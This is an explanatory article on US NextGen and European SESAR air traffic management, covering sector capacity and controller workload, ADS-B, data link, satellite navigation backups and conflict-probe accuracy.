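# NextGen and SESAR: automation and AI in US and European air traffic management

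## How air traffic is managed, and what the two programmes set out to change

In the early 2000s, the United States and Europe set out to modernise air traffic management (ATM), which keeps aircraft apart, balances traffic with capacity and organises airspace, through two public programmes, NextGen and SESAR. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which operates and regulates American air traffic control, carried out NextGen (the Next Generation Air Transportation System). SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research) brings together the European Union, national air traffic control organisations, airlines, airports and manufacturers. The Office of NextGen closed on 31 December 2025 and a new office took over its work, according to the FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025). SESAR continues under a plan that runs to 2045.

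Planners in the US and Europe expected traffic to outgrow a system in which people direct aircraft one by one, mostly by radio. Following a single flight is the easiest way to see why.

### From gate to gate

The pilots of an airliner flying from Miami to Houston across the Gulf first talk to controllers in the airport tower, who give them their route, direct them to the runway and clear them for take-off. Soon after take-off, the tower passes the flight to approach control, which guides climbing and descending aircraft around busy airports. In the United States, such a facility is called a TRACON (terminal radar approach control). Approach control then passes the flight to an en route centre, which controls aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising heights. The United States has 20 of these centres, and traffic on the Gulf routes passes through three of them: Miami, Jacksonville and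 Houston. Near Houston, the flight passes from the centre to approach control and then to the tower.

Each centre divides its airspace into blocks called sectors. One controller or a small team handles each sector on one radio frequency. At every boundary, the first controller offers the flight to the next, who accepts it. The pilots then change frequency and check in.

Throughout a flight, controllers must maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a presentation on international practice, gives the main distances. Aircraft under radar or similar surveillance must stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally, or 3 where the authorities allow it, unless they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. At 29,000 feet and above, the vertical minimum is 2,000 feet, except for aircraft that qualify for the 1,000-foot standard. Where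 controllers have no surveillance picture, as over much of the ocean, the minimum sideways distance can be as large as 100 nautical miles. A predicted loss of separation between two aircraft is called a conflict, and finding and resolving conflicts is the core of a controller's job.

In flow management, traffic managers at the centres and at a national command centre compare the number of flights they expect with the number each airport and sector can take. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, lists two remedies when the forecast is too high: open another sector, or restrict the traffic. A restriction may keep the Miami flight at its gate in clear weather until there is room in a sector hundreds of miles away.

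### Why a sector fills up

The separation minima would allow far more aircraft into a sector than controllers ever accept. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, concluded that the controller's workload limits an en route sector more than the minima do. Their model, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, estimates the fraction of a controller's time that tasks take up. They sort the tasks into four types. Background work, such as setting up displays, does not depend on traffic. Transition work comes once per aircraft per sector: accepting the flight, answering the pilots' first call, reading the flight plan. Recurring work consists of repeated checks on each aircraft. Conflict work comes from pairs of aircraft, so it grows roughly with the square of their number. Adding the four gives

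G = G_b + τ_t·N/T + τ_r·N/P + τ_c·B·N(N+1)/Q

Here G is the fraction of time in use, G_b the background share, N the average number of aircraft in the sector, T the time an aircraft takes to cross it, P the interval between checks and Q the sector's volume. Each τ is the time taken by one type of task (transition, recurring or conflict), and B is a constant that depends on closing speeds and how close two aircraft may come.

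For a typical sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, Welch and colleagues allotted 10% of the controller's time to background work, 15 seconds to each transition, 50 seconds to each conflict, and 2 seconds per aircraft every five minutes to checks. They assumed that each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross the sector. Earlier simulations had suggested that controllers feel fully loaded when tasks take up about 80% of their time, and the model reaches that level at 16 aircraft. Conflict work then takes about 38% of the controller's time and transition work 20%. With only 8 aircraft, conflict work would take about 10%. The figure of 16 matches the peaks that American sectors of this size reach, but this match gives the model limited support because the researchers adjusted several of the task times to fit observed peaks.

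The usual remedy for an overloaded sector is to split it in two and give each half its own team. Supervisors merge the halves again in quiet hours, according to an FAA specialist's answers published by ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Splitting helps only up to a point because, although it divides the conflicts between two teams, every flight that crosses the new boundary needs another handoff.

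A simple FAA rule shows the problem at its starkest. It assumes that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, which leaves the controller 36 seconds for each. A sector that takes 10 minutes to cross can then hold 17 aircraft at once, and one that takes 5 minutes can hold 8. Cut the first sector in half across the direction of flight and the two halves together hold 16. The provider has doubled its staff and gained nothing. The rule exaggerates, since it charges the same 36 seconds to every flight however short its stay, and the FAA itself warns that it ignores changes in the complexity of traffic. (A more detailed FAA method adds up measured task times and sets the limit at 90% of the controller's time.)

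The equation from Welch and colleagues is more favourable to splitting sectors, because smaller sectors have fewer conflicts. If their typical sector were cut crosswise into equal pieces, each with its own team, and nothing else changed, capacity would rise from about 16 aircraft with one team to 22 with two, 28 with four and 34 with eight, so eight times the staff would handle about twice the traffic. With eight pieces, an aircraft would also cross each sector in two and a half minutes, and SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* gives around five minutes as the point below which a sector becomes inefficient.

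Splitting sectors by height avoids much of this, because an aircraft in level flight stays with one team for as long as before. In January 2025 the FAA split a crowded Jacksonville sector at 37,000 feet. The sector, which carries traffic between Miami and Houston, had a peak capacity of 21 aircraft per 15 minutes, and the two new sectors had capacities of 20 and 21. This nearly doubled capacity, though each new sector needs its own frequency, workstation and trained controllers. A second high-level sector opened the same day, but more traffic through it overwhelmed two neighbouring sectors, so the centre used it sparingly while waiting for a third new sector to open. Splitting by height also has limits, because climbing and descending aircraft must cross every added boundary.

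The remaining option is to reduce the seconds of human work that each flight needs. SESAR's first plan set out nearly the same aim, to end the habit of "adding sectors and associated staff" whenever traffic grew.

### NextGen: one agency, seven partners

NextGen grew out of a report by a federal commission on the aerospace industry, published in November 2002. The *Vision 100—Century of Aviation Reauthorization Act* (2003) required the U.S. Secretary of Transportation to create a Joint Planning and Development Office inside the FAA, and authorised $50 million a year for it from 2004 to 2010. The office had to write an integrated plan for a system that could meet air traffic demand in 2025, including a research programme, a timetable and expected costs. The system was to be safer, more efficient and more affordable, use satellite as well as ground technology, grow with demand, and accommodate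 everything from airliners to unmanned aircraft while exposing fewer residents to noise. Congress attached no figures to these goals.

The Department of Transportation published the Integrated Plan on 15 December 2004. Its objectives for 2025 included capacity for up to three times the existing traffic, a 30% cut in domestic kerb-to-kerb travel time, and 95% punctuality despite bad weather. The planners expected air traffic control to move from directing individual flights towards managing whole flows. Data messages would replace most speech between pilots and controllers, and in some airspace flight crews would use onboard automation to help them keep their own distance from other aircraft.

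These aims covered air transport as a whole, including airport security, and their breadth drew early criticism. *Technology Pathways* (2005), the National Research Council's review of the plan, found that the plan often treated growing demand as one item among many and sometimes overlooked it, although Congress had asked for a plan to meet that demand. The staff of the House Science Committee (2008) still expected a threefold increase in traffic by 2025.

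Planning NextGen and building it were separate jobs from the start. GAO's *Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2006), a report by the congressional audit office, lists seven partners in the joint planning office: the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, the FAA, NASA and the White House science office. The FAA alone had primary responsibility for putting the system in place. Over the next decade, it took over the planning as well. According to the FAA's *Report on Air Traffic Modernization (NextGen)* (2021), the joint office moved into the FAA's air traffic branch in 2009, a reorganisation in 2011 created a NextGen office that reported directly to the head of the agency, and in 2015 Congress ordered the FAA to fold the joint office into the NextGen office.

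By then a single federal agency, the FAA, planned the ground systems, bought them with money from Congress, ran them and judged their safety. But many of the new functions work only when an aircraft carries matching equipment, and the FAA counted more than 7,000 commercial and 200,000 private and other general aviation aircraft whose owners would have to install it.

### SESAR: a shared plan for many providers

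Europe had the additional problem that each state organised its own airspace and mostly ran its own control centres, with its own equipment. The Single European Sky is the European Union's attempt to make these parts work as one system, and SESAR supplies the technology for it. The European Commission launched the Single European Sky legislation in March 2004, according to the trade publication Airport Technology.

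In 2005 the European Commission set four political goals for the Single European Sky. A consortium of 29 companies and organisations, including airlines, airports, manufacturers and national providers, then spent two years working out what air traffic management (ATM) could contribute to them. Its 21 associated partners included controllers' and pilots' associations. The Commission and EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, paid for the study. The study's main product, dated April 2008, became the first European ATM Master Plan when the Union's transport ministers endorsed it on 30 March 2009. The Commission's *European Air Traffic Management Master Plan* (2009) gives figures for both the political goals and ATM's potential contribution, and the two sets differ a good deal.

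| Area | Political goal, 2005 | First Master Plan's target for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Three times as much | 73% more than in 2004 |
| Safety | Ten times better | No more accidents or serious incidents caused by air traffic management, despite growth |
| Environment | 10% less effect from flights | 10% less effect per flight than in 2005 |
| Cost | At least 50% less for airspace users | 50% less per flight than in 2004 |

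The safety target had become much less ambitious. If traffic grew by the full 73%, keeping the number of accidents unchanged would cut the risk per flight by about 42%, whereas a tenfold improvement would cut it by 90%. Accounts also differ on the date of the capacity goal. The airline association IATA lists the tripling among goals for 2020, whereas the SESAR Consortium treated it as a longer-term objective that depended on further research.

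The target was still to halve costs, to €400 per flight, but the consortium did not expect technology alone to achieve this. Reforms outside SESAR, whose effects the consortium had not assessed, had to save €230 per flight. Within SESAR, most of the saving in the cost of control was to come from making controllers more productive through better information and advanced automation. The new concept was based on trajectory-based operations, in which everyone involved manages a flight by one shared, continually updated path instead of sector-by-sector instructions. People were to keep the central role, and the section on levels of automation discusses how far machines should share it.

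The planners estimated that all the groups involved would together invest about €30 billion by 2020. Scheduled airlines could expect to gain overall, but one stage of the plan required a high initial outlay and a long wait for the return. Business and private aviation would probably lose overall. Benefits also depended on everyone investing at about the same time, since an airline gains little from new equipment that control centres on the ground cannot use. The consortium therefore listed uneven deployment across Europe among its main risks.

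No single body in Europe has the FAA's combination of powers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (now the SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking), a public-private partnership that the Union created in 2007, manages the research and keeps the Master Plan up to date. National governments kept a say over the plan through a committee of member states, which the Commission must consult before any significant change, according to the European Commission's *The Air Traffic Management Master Plan* (2008). A separate body, the SESAR Deployment Manager, coordinates the organisations that put finished systems into service, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Learn about the European ATM Master Plan*. EUROCONTROL manages traffic flows across the continent as Network Manager, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates safety at Union level.

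The systems belong to the national air navigation service providers, such as DFS in Germany, DSNA in France and ENAV in Italy. Each buys its own equipment and recovers the cost largely through charges on the airlines that use its airspace. Member states and industry endorse each plan through the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, but their endorsement does not pay for equipment. The 2025 edition is meant to link the plan more closely to spending by tying ten deployment objectives to the investment plans that providers draw up under the Union's charging rules, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* explains. According to the same page, better air traffic management could cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 6%. The first plan aimed for a 10% cut per flight.

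Airlines that fly between the two regions did not want to equip their aircraft twice. When the transport ministers endorsed the first Master Plan, they asked the Commission to make SESAR and NextGen work together as closely as possible and to seek a mandate to negotiate a cooperation agreement with the FAA.

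## Satellite surveillance, text messages and shared data

Software can take over some of a controller's work only if it has accurate data on where each aircraft is and where it is going, and a way to send instructions to the cockpit. In the older system, radar located the aircraft, pilots navigated by ground beacons, controllers gave instructions by voice, and computers often needed custom links to share data. NextGen and SESAR set out to replace or supplement all of these.

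### Radar and ADS-B

Ground radar locates an aircraft each time its antenna sweeps the sky, and software estimates the aircraft's movement between sweeps. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aircraft works out its own position from GPS satellites and broadcasts it, along with its speed and height, typically once a second. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023), the FAA set up 634 ground stations to receive these broadcasts and relay them to control facilities. Some are on energy platforms in the Gulf of Mexico and cover airspace that conventional radar could not reach.

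With better position data, controllers can keep en route aircraft 3 nautical miles apart instead of 5, and 17 of the 20 American centres were using ADS-B for this by September 2023. Controller workload usually limits capacity more than spacing does, so the shorter distance helps mainly by reducing the number of aircraft pairs that controllers must treat as conflicts.

Since January 2020 the FAA has required aircraft to carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out, in much of the airspace it controls. A receiver, ADS-B In, is optional and shows pilots the traffic around them. The planners had proposed that crews use ADS-B In to keep their own distance from other aircraft, and from 2021 the FAA and American Airlines tested three ways of doing this. Pilots still use one, which helps them stay visually clear of the aircraft ahead. Trials of the other two, which helped crews hold a set spacing, ended in November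 2024 and February 2025. CAPA, an aviation research firm, reports that the FAA now supports requiring ADS-B In on new and existing aircraft wherever it requires ADS-B Out.

### Routes that need no beacon

Older air routes ran from one ground beacon to the next. In performance-based navigation, a route can connect points anywhere, and an onboard computer called the flight management system guides the aircraft along it using satellite positions. The basic form is area navigation (RNAV). The stricter form, required navigation performance (RNP), adds onboard monitoring that warns the crew when the position is no longer accurate enough.

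Aircraft on these routes stay closer to the centre line, which makes their paths easier to predict. By December 2022 American airports had almost 10,000 such departure, arrival and approach procedures. According to GAO, use at 30 major airports in summer 2022 was about 85% for arrival procedures and 67% for departure procedures. In May 2023 the FAA announced 169 new high-altitude routes along the East Coast.

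Precise routes concentrate noise on the people who live under the centre line. The FAA finished its new routes over south and central Florida 41 months late, partly because residents objected. Controllers must also use procedures that suit each aircraft's equipment, so in a mixed fleet, aircraft without the right avionics can slow down everyone at a busy hub.

### Jamming, spoofing and the ground-based backup

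ADS-B and satellite-based routes are both vulnerable to jamming and spoofing because they rely on a faint signal from space. Jamming masks the signal with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver may calculate a wrong position that looks valid. The aircraft can then drift off its route while its ADS-B transmitter broadcasts the same wrong position to controllers.

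A backup for navigation therefore has to work without satellites. The FAA chose distance measuring equipment (DME), ground stations from which an aircraft can measure its distance. With distances from two or more stations, the flight management system can calculate the aircraft's position and keep it on its route. According to the FAA's *NextGen Annual Report* (2024), covering en route flights nationwide and traffic around 62 busy locations requires at least 126 new stations and replacements for 50 weak ones. By September 2024 the agency had built 19. Its final report mentions "several" more in 2025 and schedules the en route work to 2030 and the work around airports from 2031 to 2035. Only aircraft with suitable DME equipment will benefit.

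DME keeps an aircraft on course, but controllers still need an independent way to see it, such as radar. The FAA has ordered more than 600 new radar units and begun to deploy them, according to the trade publication AIN (2026). European standards work on the problem is at an earlier stage. By November 2025, the European standards body EUROCAE had held three workshops on satellite interference, finished a gap analysis and put recommendations to its technical advisers, according to meeting minutes published by RTCA (2026), the American body that writes avionics standards.

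### One reroute, by voice and by data link

Controller-pilot data link replaces some radio instructions with text messages. The *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), which FAA contractor L3Harris writes for pilots, illustrates why with a flight from Atlanta to Los Angeles that needs a new route around weather or congested airspace. The new route passes through an unnamed point 64 nautical miles from a beacon coded IRW, on a bearing of 353 degrees, then continues through PNH, airway J6, DRK, airway J231, HIPPI and GABBL to an arrival procedure coded HLYWD1.

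To change an aircraft's route by voice, the controller enters the change in the centre's computer and reads all of it aloud on a frequency shared by every crew in the sector. One pilot writes it down and reads it back while the controller listens for mistakes. The crew then type it into the flight management system, check it and turn. The controller may misspeak or miss an error in the readback, the wrong crew may answer, and the pilot may mishear a digit or mistype a route heard correctly. The aircraft stays on its old route until the crew turn, and nobody else can use the frequency while the controller and pilot are talking.

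The controller makes the same change on the screen and sends it by data link to that one aircraft, as a preset message with the route filled in. The crew read it and press a LOAD button, which copies the route into the flight management system. They compare the result with the message, reply WILCO ("will comply") to accept it, and fly the new route. Nobody has to hear, repeat or type the route, which removes most of the errors above, but a controller can still choose a bad route or send it to the wrong aircraft.

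The new errors come mostly from the avionics. Some points around the world share a name, and the software on certain Boeing 737s and business jets can load the wrong one. The FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026), which covers known faults by aircraft type, warns that this would send the aircraft to the wrong place. In July 2026 the fix still had no date. On some other aircraft, LOAD leaves out the arrival procedure, so the crew in the example would have to add HLYWD1 by hand. Certain Boeing 757s and 767s can display "ghost" messages from an earlier session, with a chime and reply buttons. Older Airbus A320 software cannot decode a facility name with a space, such as "NEW YORK", and returns an error.

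If a controller has not answered a pilot's data link request after about seven and a half minutes, some Airbus displays alternate between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". L3Harris warns that pilots have mistaken this for approval and changed course without a clearance. In about a quarter of data link problems, the crew never answers the controller's message, and the controller has to go back to the radio.

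A software fault can recur on every aircraft with the same version until the aircraft's owner installs a correction, whereas a misheard digit is usually a single error. In both cases, the last check is the crew's comparison of the loaded route with the clearance. L3Harris also tells pilots to use voice for anything urgent, so they still need a clear frequency.

The measured gain in flying time is small. The NextGen Advisory Committee's *En Route Data Communications* (2024), a joint study by industry and the FAA, used flight data from January 2023 to June 2024 to estimate that sending a reroute by data link saved each flight 0.8 to 1.4 nautical miles, or about 10 seconds. It valued the saving at $10 million a year in airline operating costs, or up to $32 million if passengers' time is included. The analysts expected the saving to come from aircraft turning sooner, but controllers may also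 have sent useful reroutes that were too complicated to read aloud. The estimate does not separate the two effects.

The effect on radio use looks larger. The FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024), a briefing to the same committee, credits the en route service with saving 7.2 million minutes of radio time over 9.1 million flights since 2019, or about 48 seconds per flight across all the sectors it crossed. The FAA also credits the service with preventing 1.8 million readback errors, roughly one for every five flights, though this can only be an estimate because nobody can count errors that did not happen. Controllers still have to prepare messages and watch for replies, so less radio time does not necessarily mean less work. Airlines in the committee's survey also complained that using data link can take a lot of time.

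### Where data link works

According to the FAA's final NextGen report, the programme, Data Comm, provides departure clearances at 65 airports and continuous en route service at all 20 centres in the contiguous United States. In June 2026, however, L3Harris told pilots that en route uplinks and route requests were temporarily off at the New York and Washington centres, with a solution expected that year.

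The FAA guarantees the link only above 16,000 feet and around the 65 airports that offer it. It has no plans to extend the link to approach control, so controllers there will go on using voice. Even at the 65 airports, the tower system cannot send the runway and departure procedure in a form that the aircraft can load, so pilots enter them by hand. Airlines have long asked the FAA to fix this.

The en route service is also incomplete. "Full services", due in 2027, will add holding instructions and approval to deviate around storms. In October 2024, when the service ran around the clock at 17 centres, 41% of airline flights used it. Business aviation has adopted it quickly. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) cites FAA data showing that 3,689 general aviation aircraft and 3,473 from the main airline fleets used en route data link over three months of 2025. The airline aircraft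 fly far more often, so these counts are a poor guide to each group's share of the messages.

### The aircraft's own forecast

ADS-B gives controllers an aircraft's present position. To predict a conflict or set an arrival time, ground software also needs the aircraft's future path, which it usually estimates from the flight plan, the wind and the typical performance of the aircraft type. The aircraft's flight management system forecasts this path better because it holds the route the crew have loaded and the aircraft's own weight and speed.

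European regulators want aircraft to send a forecast of their flight path to the ground automatically. The message, called the Extended Projected Profile, lists the points ahead and the height and time at which the aircraft expects to reach each one. A ground system sets up a "contract" with the aircraft that fixes which data it will send and when. The forecast is only as accurate as the route stored in the onboard computer. If a controller tells the crew by voice to fly a heading and they steer by hand, the stored route no longer matches the path the aircraft is flying.

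According to the ATM Master Plan portal, aircraft that fly above about 28,500 feet in Europe must send the message if they receive their first airworthiness certificate on or after 31 December 2027. Older aircraft are exempt, so the data will cover only part of the traffic for years unless airlines upgrade voluntarily. Lufthansa Group is upgrading 134 Airbus A320s from 2026, according to the trade article *ADS-C EPP*. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) is more guarded, writing only that the scheme "is claimed to" improve the use of arrival times and trajectory data.

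### Publish once, read many times

A trajectory is more useful when the next centre, the destination airport and the airline can all see it. Under the older approach, engineers built a custom connection for each pair of systems, so fully connecting ten systems could take 45 links. System Wide Information Management (SWIM) is a shared service, so each system needs only one link to it. A provider publishes flight, weather, airspace or surveillance data in a standard format, and authorised users subscribe to what they need.

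The FAA launched its version in 2007. By 2024, 51 organisations were supplying data for more than 200 services, and in 2025 the agency finished connecting 38 approach control facilities. Sharing data also spreads errors to every subscriber and gives intruders more ways in. GAO lists cybersecurity among NextGen's continuing difficulties for this reason. The FAA uses digital certificates to confirm who is connecting, and in 2024 it approved a new product to manage them.

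### Two standards for the same message

The American data link service, Data Comm, uses FANS 1/A, a set of messages and avionics that many long-haul aircraft already carried for ocean crossings. Europe's domestic service uses the Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN), which has different protocols and message formats. An aircraft equipped for only one cannot use a ground system that supports only the other.

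The standards bodies have defined a common successor, Baseline 2, which includes the trajectory message. A companion standard describes how Baseline 2 ground systems can serve aircraft that have only FANS 1/A. RTCA (2026) lists these documents among those the FAA intends to cite in its guidance on approving aircraft equipment. In Europe, ground systems must handle both ATN and FANS messages by December 2027, according to Airtel ATN, a company that sells such systems.

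The European and US timetables still differ. Europe will require Baseline 2 equipment on new aircraft from the end of 2027. The FAA plans to build its next set of en route functions around the existing FANS messages and does not expect to settle the scope of those functions until late 2029. An airline that flies in both regions may therefore pay for equipment that only one of them can fully use.

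### Who pays for the equipment

Apart from ADS-B Out, the FAA left airlines free to decide what to install. The latest American counts show how much difference compulsion makes.

| Equipment | Aircraft that have it | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B Out | All those of the main commercial carriers; 71% of all registered aircraft | April 2023 | GAO |
| ADS-B In | 60% of all registered aircraft | April 2023 | GAO |
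| Area navigation (RNAV) | 99% of air transport aircraft | September 2022 | GAO |
| Required navigation performance (RNP) | 99% of air transport aircraft for some procedures, 78% to 88% for others | September 2022 | GAO |
| Data link for departure clearances | More than 11,000 | 2025 | FAA |
| Data link en route | More than 8,000 | 2025 | FAA |

The European dashboard described in ansperformance.eu's *Fleet CNS capability* identifies each aircraft's equipment from its flight plan, so it misses aircraft that fly without one, including much of general aviation.

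Regional airlines were the largest gap in data link use among American carriers, with none of their aircraft equipped in January 2023. A regional airline often flies for several larger carriers, and it is unclear which of them should pay for the equipment and pilot training. Some airlines also find it cheaper to wait for new aircraft than to refit old ones. An FAA incentive that ran from 2014 to 2019 put data link on more than 2,465 aircraft, against a goal of 1,900, but by April 2023 the FAA had budgeted nothing similar for regional aircraft.

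Delays to ground systems further weaken the case for buying data link equipment. Many airlines had counted on the later data link functions when they decided to buy it, and their representatives objected in 2023 when the FAA's plan for those functions slipped to 2029.

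## How existing automation predicts conflicts and schedules traffic

Controllers and traffic managers in the US and Europe use software to predict conflicts, put arrivals in order and work out which flights should wait on the ground. Nearly all of it is conventional automation: engineers write the rules by hand, and the same inputs always produce the same result. Each tool needs a prediction of where aircraft will be, from seconds to several hours ahead, and an error in that prediction affects everything the tool calculates from it.

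### Predicting a trajectory

A trajectory predictor takes the route and cruising height from the flight plan, and the aircraft's current position, height and speed from surveillance. It combines these with the wind from a weather forecast and a table of the usual speeds and rates of climb and descent for that aircraft type.

The software first draws the route as a line across the map, with curves at the turns. It then adds heights from the performance table and any height restrictions on the route. Last, it combines airspeed with wind to get ground speed, and divides distance by ground speed to find when the aircraft will reach each point. An aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots and a 30-knot tailwind has a ground speed of 480 knots and covers 60 nautical miles in 7.5 minutes. If the real tailwind is 20 knots, the aircraft arrives about 10 seconds later than predicted.

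According to *Flight plans and trajectories*, an online guide to European flight data, EUROCONTROL's network flow system converts each flight plan into a series of points with a position, height and time before the aircraft leaves the gate. It also lists the blocks of airspace that the flight will cross, and repeats the calculation whenever the airline changes the plan.

Once an aircraft is in the air, the software can check its prediction against the actual track. *Analysis of Conflict Detection Performance for Trajectory-Based Descent Operations* (Gaydos, Liao and colleagues, 2013), a study by the research organisation MITRE, describes how this works in ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), the main computer system in American en route centres. ERAM places a box around the aircraft's predicted position and rebuilds the trajectory if the aircraft leaves the box. To predict speed, it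 takes a weighted average of the planned speed, the latest tracked speed and a smoothed speed from the last several reports. Averaging reduces the error from an out-of-date plan, but a brief change in speed can distort the forecast for the next several minutes.

The four inputs usually don't include the aircraft's weight, when the crew will start descending or the controller's next instruction, all of which the predictor needs. Predictions are least accurate for climbs and descents. If an aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute instead of the 2,000 in the table, after five minutes it is 2,500 feet below its predicted height, more than twice the usual vertical separation minimum.

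### The geometry of a conflict

For two aircraft in straight flight at the same height, finding a conflict takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After a time t, the aircraft are |r + vt| apart. This distance is smallest when

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

The dot product r·v is the product of the eastward parts of r and v plus the product of their northward parts. If t is negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart. Otherwise, the software puts t into |r + vt| to get the miss distance and compares it with the separation minimum.

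Suppose that A is at (0, 0) and flies east at 480 knots. B is at (60, −56), which means 60 nautical miles east and 56 south of A, and flies north at 480 knots. The calculation runs as follows:

- r = (60, −56) and v = (−480, 480)
- r·v = −28,800 − 26,880 = −55,680
- |v|² = 480² + 480² = 460,800
- t = 55,680/460,800 = 0.1208 hours, or 7.25 minutes
- r + vt = (2, 2), so the miss distance is √8, or about 2.8 miles

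If the minimum separation is 5 miles, this is a conflict. The two aircraft approach each other at about 679 knots and would be less than 5 miles apart for only about 44 seconds.

The miss distance depends heavily on A's speed. It is about 2.0 miles if A actually flies at 490 knots and about 3.7 at 470. An alert would be correct in all three cases. A 10-knot error puts A only 1.2 miles out of place after 7.25 minutes, but 3.3 miles after 20. The table shows the same encounter predicted from both distances.

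| A's real speed | Miss distance, predicted 7.25 minutes ahead | Miss distance, predicted 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 490 knots | 2.0 miles | 0.5 miles |
| 480 knots | 2.8 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 470 knots | 3.7 miles | 5.2 miles |

The 10-knot error is enough to cause a false or missed alert when the software predicts 20 minutes ahead. If the software uses 480 knots but A flies at 470, it predicts a miss distance of 2.8 miles and alerts the controller, but the aircraft pass 5.2 miles apart. If the software uses 470 knots but A flies at 480, it predicts 5.2 miles and gives no alert, though the aircraft are on course to pass 2.8 miles apart.

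Engineers can reduce missed alerts by adding a buffer. A tool that alerted at any predicted miss distance below 7.5 miles would catch the missed conflict above, but it would also alert controllers to many pairs of aircraft that were going to pass safely at 6 or 7 miles. Waiting longer to alert improves accuracy because errors have less time to grow, but it leaves the controller fewer ways to resolve the conflict. Air traffic control therefore uses separate tools for the last couple of minutes and for earlier planning.

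### Warnings for the last two minutes

A short-term conflict alert is a safety net for conflicts the controller has overlooked. Its look-ahead is short enough for simple prediction to work fairly well. In one example, a 10-knot error shifts the miss distance by only about a quarter of a mile over two minutes.

European conflict alert systems usually look one or two minutes ahead, according to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*. They use surveillance data for each aircraft's position and height, and generally assume it will stay on its present track. The American system, Conflict Alert, looks 2.5 minutes ahead in en route airspace and 40 seconds ahead near airports, according to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*. It first discards pairs that are too far apart to matter, then examines the rest more closely. Near airports it runs three checks: one projects both aircraft forward in straight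 lines, another looks for pairs that are already very close, and a third gives early warning about aircraft that are manoeuvring.

The straight-line assumption fails when an aircraft is about to turn or level off. If one aircraft is climbing towards another but will stop 1,000 feet below it, the software may warn of a conflict that both crews and the controller have already prevented. A SESAR improvement addresses this with data that many aircraft already transmit. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the software reads the height the crew have selected on the autopilot and the aircraft's rate of turn. The selected height can also reveal a mistake before the aircraft moves, for example when a pilot has misheard a clearance and set the wrong level.

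EUROCONTROL (2017) tells providers to ignore the alert when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take, because its only purpose is to improve safety. It also warns that the alert works only if nuisance alerts stay below an acceptable level and the warning leaves enough time to act. In the seconds available, the controller has to notice and understand the alert, choose an instruction and give it, and the crew have to respond.

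### ERAM and its planning tool

ERAM combines surveillance with flight plans, runs the controllers' screens and passes flight data between sectors and centres. It replaced software from the 1960s and has run at all 20 American en route centres since 2015. According to an archived FAA page, each centre can now track 1,900 aircraft at once, up from 1,100, and use 64 radars instead of 24. The additional radars extend a centre's coverage further beyond its own boundaries.

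A busy sector usually has two controllers. The radar controller talks to pilots and keeps their aircraft apart, while the radar associate looks further ahead and coordinates with other sectors. Both can use ERAM's planning tool, the En Route Decision Support Tool. Its conflict probe compares predicted trajectories 3 to 20 minutes ahead and checks them against restricted airspace.

To allow for uncertainty, the probe measures the distance between the boxes around the aircraft as well as the distance between their predicted paths. According to *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, an FAA study by Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), an alert is red if the predicted paths come closer than the minimum and yellow if only the boxes do. The probe mutes an alert if the conflict would arise only on a part of the flight that the controller has not yet cleared, such as a later climb.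 In the 20-minute example, a predicted distance of 2.8 miles would produce a red alert, and 5.2 miles would normally produce a yellow one.

ERAM also estimates how likely each conflict is. If a conflict is unlikely, ERAM withholds the alert and keeps checking the pair of aircraft, since a later and better prediction may show no problem. The probability needed to trigger an alert depends on the time remaining, so it may be higher for a conflict 15 minutes away than for one 4 minutes away.

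The tool can also test a change before the controller makes it. If a pilot asks for a higher level, the controller enters it as a trial plan and the probe checks the new path for conflicts. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of its order for controllers, says controllers should make every effort to grant a request that produces no alerts, unless the change would cause problems for another sector. Controllers must not substitute a predicted position for a radar position or use a predicted height to confirm the real one.

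The order also requires controllers to enter changes promptly. If a controller turns an aircraft by voice and does not record the turn, the probe keeps comparing other flights with a path the aircraft has left. This makes the probe least reliable when controllers are busiest, because they are giving many spoken instructions and have little time to type.

### How often the probe is wrong

Gaydos and colleagues tested the probe on simulated traffic in one part of the Denver centre's airspace. The arriving aircraft followed computer-generated speeds and routes designed to bring them to a set point on time, and descended with engines near idle to save fuel. Over about 90 minutes, with 36 arrivals and 44 aircraft passing through, the probe gave 7 true alerts and 35 false ones, and missed no conflicts. The researchers counted an alert as true only if it came at least three minutes before the loss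 of separation and did not disappear.

They then tried six changes to the software's settings. Five did not change the number of false alerts. The other, shrinking the box around each aircraft, reduced it to 33, and combining four of the changes did no better. About 45% of the false alerts involved an arrival and an aircraft passing through. A major cause was the software's poor prediction of the start of the descent. ERAM had no way to receive the planned descent speed, and its trajectory model could not have used it.

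These results are a poor guide to the rate of false alerts in daily use. The scenario was designed with passing traffic close to the arrivals, which made conflicts harder to predict, but it left out wind errors and differences in aircraft weight, which made them easier to predict. Seven conflicts are also too few to estimate the rate of missed alerts, since a probe that missed a third of all conflicts would still catch seven in a row about 6% of the time. There is stronger evidence that changing settings could not make up for missing information about the descent.

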